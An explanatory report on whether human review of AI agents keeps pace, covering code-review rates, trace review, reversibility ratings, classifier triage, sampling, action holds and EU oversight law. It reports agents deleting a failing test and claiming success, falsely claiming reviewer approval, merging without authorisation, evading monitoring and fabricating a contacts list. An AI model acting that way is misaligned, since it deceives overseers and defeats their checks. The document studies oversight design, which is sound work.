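The company's reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, since a reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct change. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled.

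Code review normally happens before a change takes effect. When the company lets a change through with only an automated review, any human inspection has to happen afterwards, perhaps only once something breaks. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers rather than by having them review faster.

Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They drew about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. So AI authorship did not make reviewers pay less attention to a change, and human review became less common for all changes as the volume grew.

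### Review at other organisations

Other studies suggest that reviewing less is common but not universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and that share hardly changed after agents arrived. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically eight percentage points lower.

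That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. "Fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, had the lowest review rates. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these operators' pull requests, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But the group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Agents may have reduced review of the group's work further, but they did not cause the whole difference.

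*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, even though newcomers know less about what their changes might break. Among pull requests that people wrote alone, newcomers' changes took longer to merge.

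*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than those from people. All five agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, possibly because their changes were smaller and more focused. However, comments are an imperfect measure of human attention. Bots wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied, so researchers have to exclude bot comments to tell whether people are reading.

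### What a flat revert rate can hide

He and colleagues found that the *revert rate*, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, declined a little. One might expect it to rise if reviewers were missing many more errors. The merge rate also fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Within two weeks of merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

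One explanation is that the company used to review more changes than it needed to. Developers can usually undo a change to code, the AI reviewers may catch many mistakes, and people may still review the changes that matter most. If so, reviewing 68% of changes could protect the company about as well as reviewing 89% did.

Developers can revert only the mistakes they notice, so the revert rate can stay the same while the number of undetected defects grows. Suppose 2% of 1,000 changes are defective, and developers notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is 1%, and 10 defects remain. Now suppose there are 3,100 changes, 4% are defective, and developers notice and revert only a quarter of those. The revert rate is still 1%, but 93 defects remain, about nine times as many.

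Some of the company's figures are consistent with this. At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI. Developers may also repair a defect with another change instead of reverting the first one, particularly if later code depends on it, and a count of reverts would not include that repair.

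The researchers regard their results as evidence against a *sudden* drop in quality. They had no data on customer incidents or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and defects that take a year to surface would not yet appear in records ending in April 2026. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects. The evidence supports less review of changes that are easy to undo, at least for a few months, but not of changes that move money or expose customers' data, because reverting the code can't undo their effects.

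### Replacing a reader with tests

Reading all of a very large change may not be realistic. Suppose an agent translates a 500,000-line program into another programming language, and a reviewer can inspect 300 lines an hour. She would need about 1,670 hours, or nearly 42 working weeks. Ten reviewers could finish in just over four weeks if they could keep up that pace for eight hours a day, but the agent might finish a second version in that time.

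Translating a program is one of the better cases for relying on tests, because the original already shows the right behaviour and developers can run the same tests on both versions. The tests can then replace a reader's judgement about whether the new program does what the old one did, but only in the situations they cover. A program that passes may also be insecure or difficult to change later. The experiment with 36 programmers showed the risk of relying on tests on a small scale, since all of its silent defects passed the automatic checks.

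Reviewers can rely on passing tests only if the agent has not tampered with them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. Anyone who read only its final summary, or saw that all the remaining tests passed, would have had no reason to look for the missing one.

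Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of the sessions and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2%. Some agents merged changes without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen sessions has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding no severe misrepresentation.

An agent's account of its work can also mislead a reviewer even when it is sincere. According to Help Net Security, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside the code tends to accept the purpose it states, which makes the review less independent. As agents write more of the code and tests, reviewers also start to judge what is normal by that work. If the agents consistently overlook one kind of error, their tests may miss it too.

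### Reconstructing what an agent did

A reviewer who doesn't trust the summary can check the *trace*, the record of an agent's steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe this kind of review at a computational biology laboratory they observed during fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists there gave agents ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a result, and examined the outputs, traces and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously.

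Sometimes an agent seemed to have completed a task, and only a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. In other cases the test itself was at fault, for example because it used a flawed reference or a prompt that changed what the team was testing. Even a careful reviewer could have reached the wrong verdict by comparing the output with a flawed reference.

Passi and Singh distinguish the way an agent works from a scientific method, which is a procedure that other scientists accept and can repeat or challenge. An agent improvises its way to a goal, and even a correct number may rest on assumptions that the result doesn't show. If the agent drops several measurements as errors, a scientist has to know which ones and why before she can rely on the average. Judging results, which Patil and colleagues preferred for agents' actions, therefore works badly here. The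 scientist has to inspect the steps, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she understands what the system can do, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. Companies often provide an undo option or a pause button without meeting these conditions, then hold the user responsible for any failure. The fieldwork shows how such reviews go wrong but not how often. The laboratory was also testing agents deliberately, so its staff were probably looking harder for errors than most users would.

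Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and identified where each error began. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, a reviewer who starts from the visible failure might therefore have to work back through about 67 steps to find the error.

In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. A person who looked only at the end of the log would see just an agent waiting for a reply. They would have to read the beginning to discover that it had also renamed an account, a change that nobody reversed.

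In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person reviewing the trace could in principle have spotted the problem in time. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to undo the damage in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

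Claude also did the annotation for this study. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often a reviewer would find similar contradictions in successful runs, where they would be false alarms. Human labels have weaknesses too. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, the coordinating agent had crashed and the surrounding software had issued a final answer that no agent wrote, but the original human annotators mostly blamed a different agent.

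Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, fetch their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Recording every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents could be too expensive, and several companies may each hold part of the record without sharing it. If an agent rejects a client because another company's service returned the wrong credit history, the bank's reviewer may see the rejection but not the record that would explain it.

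## Ways to bring review back inside the reversal window

Hiring alone is unlikely to bring review back inside the reversal window. Training, better tools and new staff all raise reviewers' capacity, but according to Naito, AI-assisted output can grow faster. An organisation can also give each reviewer fewer items, make each item quicker to review, lengthen the window, slow the agent down or make its actions easier to undo.

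### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

Reviewers have more time for dangerous actions if they can leave the others alone. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how well someone can undo them, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. Their draft ratings cover 536 tools that agents can use:

| Class | Share of tools | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
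| No effect | 62% | Act alone |
| Exactly restorable | 6% | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | 3% | Ask first, or stay within a budget |
| Hard to recover | 7% | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | 22% | Never act alone |

The share of tools with irreversible effects is far higher than the 0.8% of actions that Anthropic found to be irreversible, partly because an agent may have a tool for deleting accounts and hardly ever use it.

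Reversibility doesn't replace severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone undoes it. A shop could combine the two as follows:

| | Undo possible | No undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Let it run and check a sample | Let it run within a fixed budget |
| Large loss | Review it within the window, ahead of smaller items | Require approval first |

Under this arrangement, only large irreversible actions have to wait for a person, and only large reversible ones need a prompt review afterwards.

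Sorting by reversibility doesn't necessarily save reviewers work. Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded agent runs to work out when different rules would have required approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their reversibility rule would have required 1,904 approvals, and a simple rule requiring approval before any change to data would have required 1,895. In the attacked runs, their rule would have stopped all 29 of the harmful actions they could identify, while the simple rule would have stopped 18, but the whole advantage came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. A rule requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have needed 1,087 approvals but stopped only nine of the 29.

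The main danger is that a wrong label lets a harmful action through without review. When Sufi rechecked 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class. The right label can also depend on circumstances. In one experiment, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

*Revisable by Design* proposes calculating a task's "reversibility ratio" from its tools before the task starts. This could help a manager estimate how much review the task will need, but the browser experiment suggests that a list of tools is not always enough. *POLAR* instead searches for a way to reverse each tool call and rejects those that aren't reversible enough.

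### Letting software look first

Software can also make a first pass and leave people only the doubtful cases. Since August 2026, Claude Code has used such a check by default for new sessions on several of its plans, instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits within the project and harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A classifier checks the rest before they run. Its quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first flags. An organisation could use the same design to choose which completed actions a person should inspect.

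The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. But it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Hurried people may do much worse. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary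 use. The experiment also did not test reviewers with a short list of suspicious actions.

The check adds a brief delay to the actions it judges, and after a wrongly blocked action the agent usually has to make only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

Breast screening provides stronger evidence for machine triage, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and researchers can count them. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, software rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk images, while two read the high-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% of examinations went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). If two people would otherwise have read every examination, triage cut the average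 number of readings by 45%, from 2 to about 1.1.

This agrees with *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which reports a 44% fall in reading work. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that reviewers can safely leave low-risk items unread.

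### What a machine filter can hide

As with suppressed bank alerts, reviewers never see the actions that a filter wrongly passes. Anthropic's 52 test cases also exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier might miss a larger share of these unnoticed actions.

The filter may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that the two often use the same model, or models from one company trained on similar data. The post is an opinion without measurements, but one of Anthropic's findings is consistent with it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The agent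 may have misread the user's request in the same way.

A filter can give much less protection when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's actions is wrong. A filter that misses 17% of errors leaves about one wrong action in 600. If it misses half of them because it misreads the same requests as the agent, it leaves one in 200.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. This doesn't help if the agent and the classifier both misunderstand the user. Combining models from different companies may help, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a case where this was not enough. In 2025, an OpenAI agent invented a list of 93 contacts. An Anthropic agent that was asked to find the list created an empty file with a suitable name, and other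 agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

### Checking a random sample of unflagged actions

A company can measure the filter's misses by having people check a random sample of the actions it passed. If a share p of these actions is wrong, each check has a chance of 1 − p of finding nothing. The chance that n checks find at least one error is therefore

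1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach 95%, n has to be about 3/p. At two minutes a check, the work grows as follows:

| Errors among unflagged actions | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If she recognises only 60%, she needs about 5,000 checks instead of 3,000 for an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

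If 3,000 perfect checks find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But agents that make a billion decisions a month could still make almost a million errors in that time. The estimate also goes out of date when the agent or the filter changes. A reviewer who checks 20 actions a day needs 150 days to reach 3,000, and the company may have changed its model several times by then.

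Reviewing a sample leaves the errors outside it uncorrected. Suppose the filter passes 100,000 refunds in a month and 100 of them are wrong. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error, but on average it contains only three. The other 97 refunds stay with customers who shouldn't have received them. If the three errors reveal a common cause, the shop can search for other refunds with the same problem.

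Sampling is meant to measure the filter, so it doesn't have to happen within the reversal window. Reviewers can take as long as they need, and the agent doesn't have to slow down. But sampling leaves reviewers less time for urgent items.

### Giving reviewers a summary of the evidence

If each review takes half as long, a reviewer can do twice as many. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to direct a reviewer to the few decisions that matter in a long record. For example, an agent analysing a survey might drop incomplete responses, a choice that the record may mention only once.

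One method divides the record of what an agent did into pieces and notes where each came from. Fixed rules then group the pieces by activity, so that a request appears with the agent's action and its response. The rules also link related activities. An AI monitor reads the organised record and lists decisions that the user should check, with the evidence for each.

Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models as monitors on 300 software examples, divided equally among three tasks:

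- The researchers removed requirements from the instructions, and the monitor had to find where the code had made a choice that the instructions no longer settled.
- They changed a program's behaviour in ways that its existing tests did not detect, and the monitor had to find the changes.
- They took real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something, hid the objection, and asked the monitor to identify the decision behind it.

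The method improved most of the scores. In the real sessions, the two best monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence 61% of the time, compared with 55% when they read the original record. On the changed programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 out of 1 for finding the right lines of code, up from 0.46, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed the same.

Long records remained difficult. Three models that read the original sessions found correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third but 42% of the longest. The method raised the rate for the longest third to 53%.

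Even the best monitors found none of the right evidence in 39% of the real sessions. In those sessions, a reviewer who reads only the summary could easily overlook the decision, and a short, tidy summary might make her more confident that nothing is missing.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on five research tasks based on known problems. With it, Codex reported issues to the user that it otherwise left out, such as validation data that had leaked into training. These are selected examples, and the main experiments scored AI monitors, not people, so neither shows how much time a reviewer would save. Reid and colleagues suggest a suitable test, in which reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished task and are measured on accuracy and time. Preparing the summary also takes time, which matters most when the window is only a few minutes.

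### Delaying actions and staging their effects

Many email services wait before sending a message so that people can cancel it. A shop could do the same with refunds. At 29 refunds an hour, the employee from the earlier examples reviews 37% of them too late if she has one hour to recall each payment. If the shop first holds every payment for two hours, she has three hours to decide and reviews 5% too late.

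The hold also delays customers who are owed a refund. The shop can cut their average wait from two hours to about 52 minutes by paying as soon as the employee approves the refund. But the hold cannot make up for a lasting shortage of reviewers. If 60 refunds arrive each hour and she can handle 30, the longer allowance lets her review in time those that arrive in roughly the first three hours, instead of only the first hour. She still reaches later refunds too late.

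The shop must also choose what happens if nobody reviews a refund before the hold ends. If the software pays it anyway, errors get through whenever reviewers fall behind. If it cancels the payment, the shop avoids those errors but some customers don't get their money. When nobody had reviewed an ordinary user's post in time, Meta went ahead with its original decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the opposite choice, in which a deferred action that times out can be rolled back. The agent then returns to an earlier state and compensates for any steps that have already taken effect.

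Another option is to let the agent finish its work but hold the result until someone has reviewed it. According to Anthropic, agents at the robotics company Nuro do research overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. The agents don't have to wait for approval at each step, but the longer a pull request waits for review, the more likely it is to conflict with other people's work. Rejecting a draft also doesn't undo what the agent did outside it, such as emailing a supplier.

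### Slowing agents when reviewers reach their limit

Reid and colleagues, in a report for the Australian government, propose limiting how many items a reviewer receives. An organisation would set a separate limit for each level of risk and each period of time. When the load exceeds a limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Managers would track the age of the review queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each approval, how often reviewers overrule or escalate a decision, and how many planted errors they find.

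The proposal gives no figure for a safe load, but Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation can estimate one by comparing what reviewers catch when they have ample time with what they catch under their usual load. They recommend these controls but don't report a trial of them.

The limit has to take effect before reviews are late, because the refunds already waiting still need review after the agent is paused. Suppose the shop has an hour to recall a refund and cancelling it takes ten minutes, so the employee must decide within 50 minutes. If each review took exactly two minutes, she could finish 25 waiting refunds just in time. With the random review times from the earlier examples, she would be late with the last of the 25 nearly half the time. If the shop paused the agent when 17 were waiting, she would be late with the last one about 4% of the time.

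Limiting how fast the agent acts can cause long delays. If customers request 60 refunds an hour and the shop lets the agent issue 27, the queue grows by 33 customers an hour and reaches 264 after an eight-hour day. Delaying refunds is usually safer than paying the wrong people, but the delays are much more visible, so managers may be tempted to raise the limit just when it starts to work. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access or reverse its work, which would let them act without waiting for a manager.

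### Reversing actions that share a cause

Making actions easier to undo helps when a review comes late. Suppose an agent's memory wrongly lists the return period as 90 days instead of 30, and the agent issues 100 refunds because of the error. If an employee needs 12 minutes to cancel each refund and explain it to the customer, the job takes 20 hours. A program that could find and cancel the whole group might do much of that work in minutes. The Australian government could refund Robodebt's victims in bulk because it knew which debts relied on income averaging.

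Correcting the agent's memory leaves the refunds in place, along with any other notes the agent saved based on the mistake. Deleting everything it did afterwards would remove good work too. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that instead traces which claims, plans and later memories depended on the faulty one. It keeps those with independent support, disables memories without it and repeats only the steps needed for a corrected answer.

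In 150 test cases, the program produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The program also kept all the sound memories and was faster because it repeated less work, using 41.8% fewer calls to a language model. But it left more of the problem in place, so the original failure was more likely to return when the agent used the repaired memory again (26.6% compared with 12.1%).

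The method also works only after someone has identified the faulty memory, and it cannot undo effects outside the agent's own records. The program could find which refunds relied on the 90-day rule, but the shop would still have to recall the money while that was still possible.

Such tracing is possible only if the software records an action's consequences when the agent acts, as *Always-On Agents* notes. Recording can slow the whole system down. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents RETRO, a system that repairs a computer after a break-in. RETRO undoes the attacker's actions and their indirect effects, then repeats the legitimate actions that the attack had influenced.

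In tests with ten attacks, RETRO could often repair the computer without a user's help. But in normal operation it increased running time by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. These figures come from a 2010 prototype, so a modern system might do better.

An undo can also remove the wrong change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague saved a change to shared code after an agent had saved its own. The command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the recorded history and left the agent's in place. A safeguard that first checked for later changes prevented this, but left the undo for someone else to finish. With grouped reversal, one mistaken judgement could reverse hundreds of correct actions, so it makes sense to check a few of the actions by hand first.

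### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers' powers include reversing the system's output and stopping the system. An agent that issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but software that screens job applicants usually would.

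The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 sets no maximum review time, no ratio of reviewers to systems and no limit on a reviewer's load. Its closest equivalent to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

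*Article 14 at runtime*, another post on the Commission's forum, argues that a company using agents needs evidence for every consequential action. Software would permit each action, refuse it or send it to a person, and record the reason. The post acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical design, so this is an interpretation, not a stated requirement. A company could also keep such records and still review the actions too late.

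The duty to let people reverse an output could imply a deadline, since a reviewer who always arrives after the reversal window closes cannot reverse anything. But the article does not state one, so companies and regulators will have to decide how quickly a person must be able to act.
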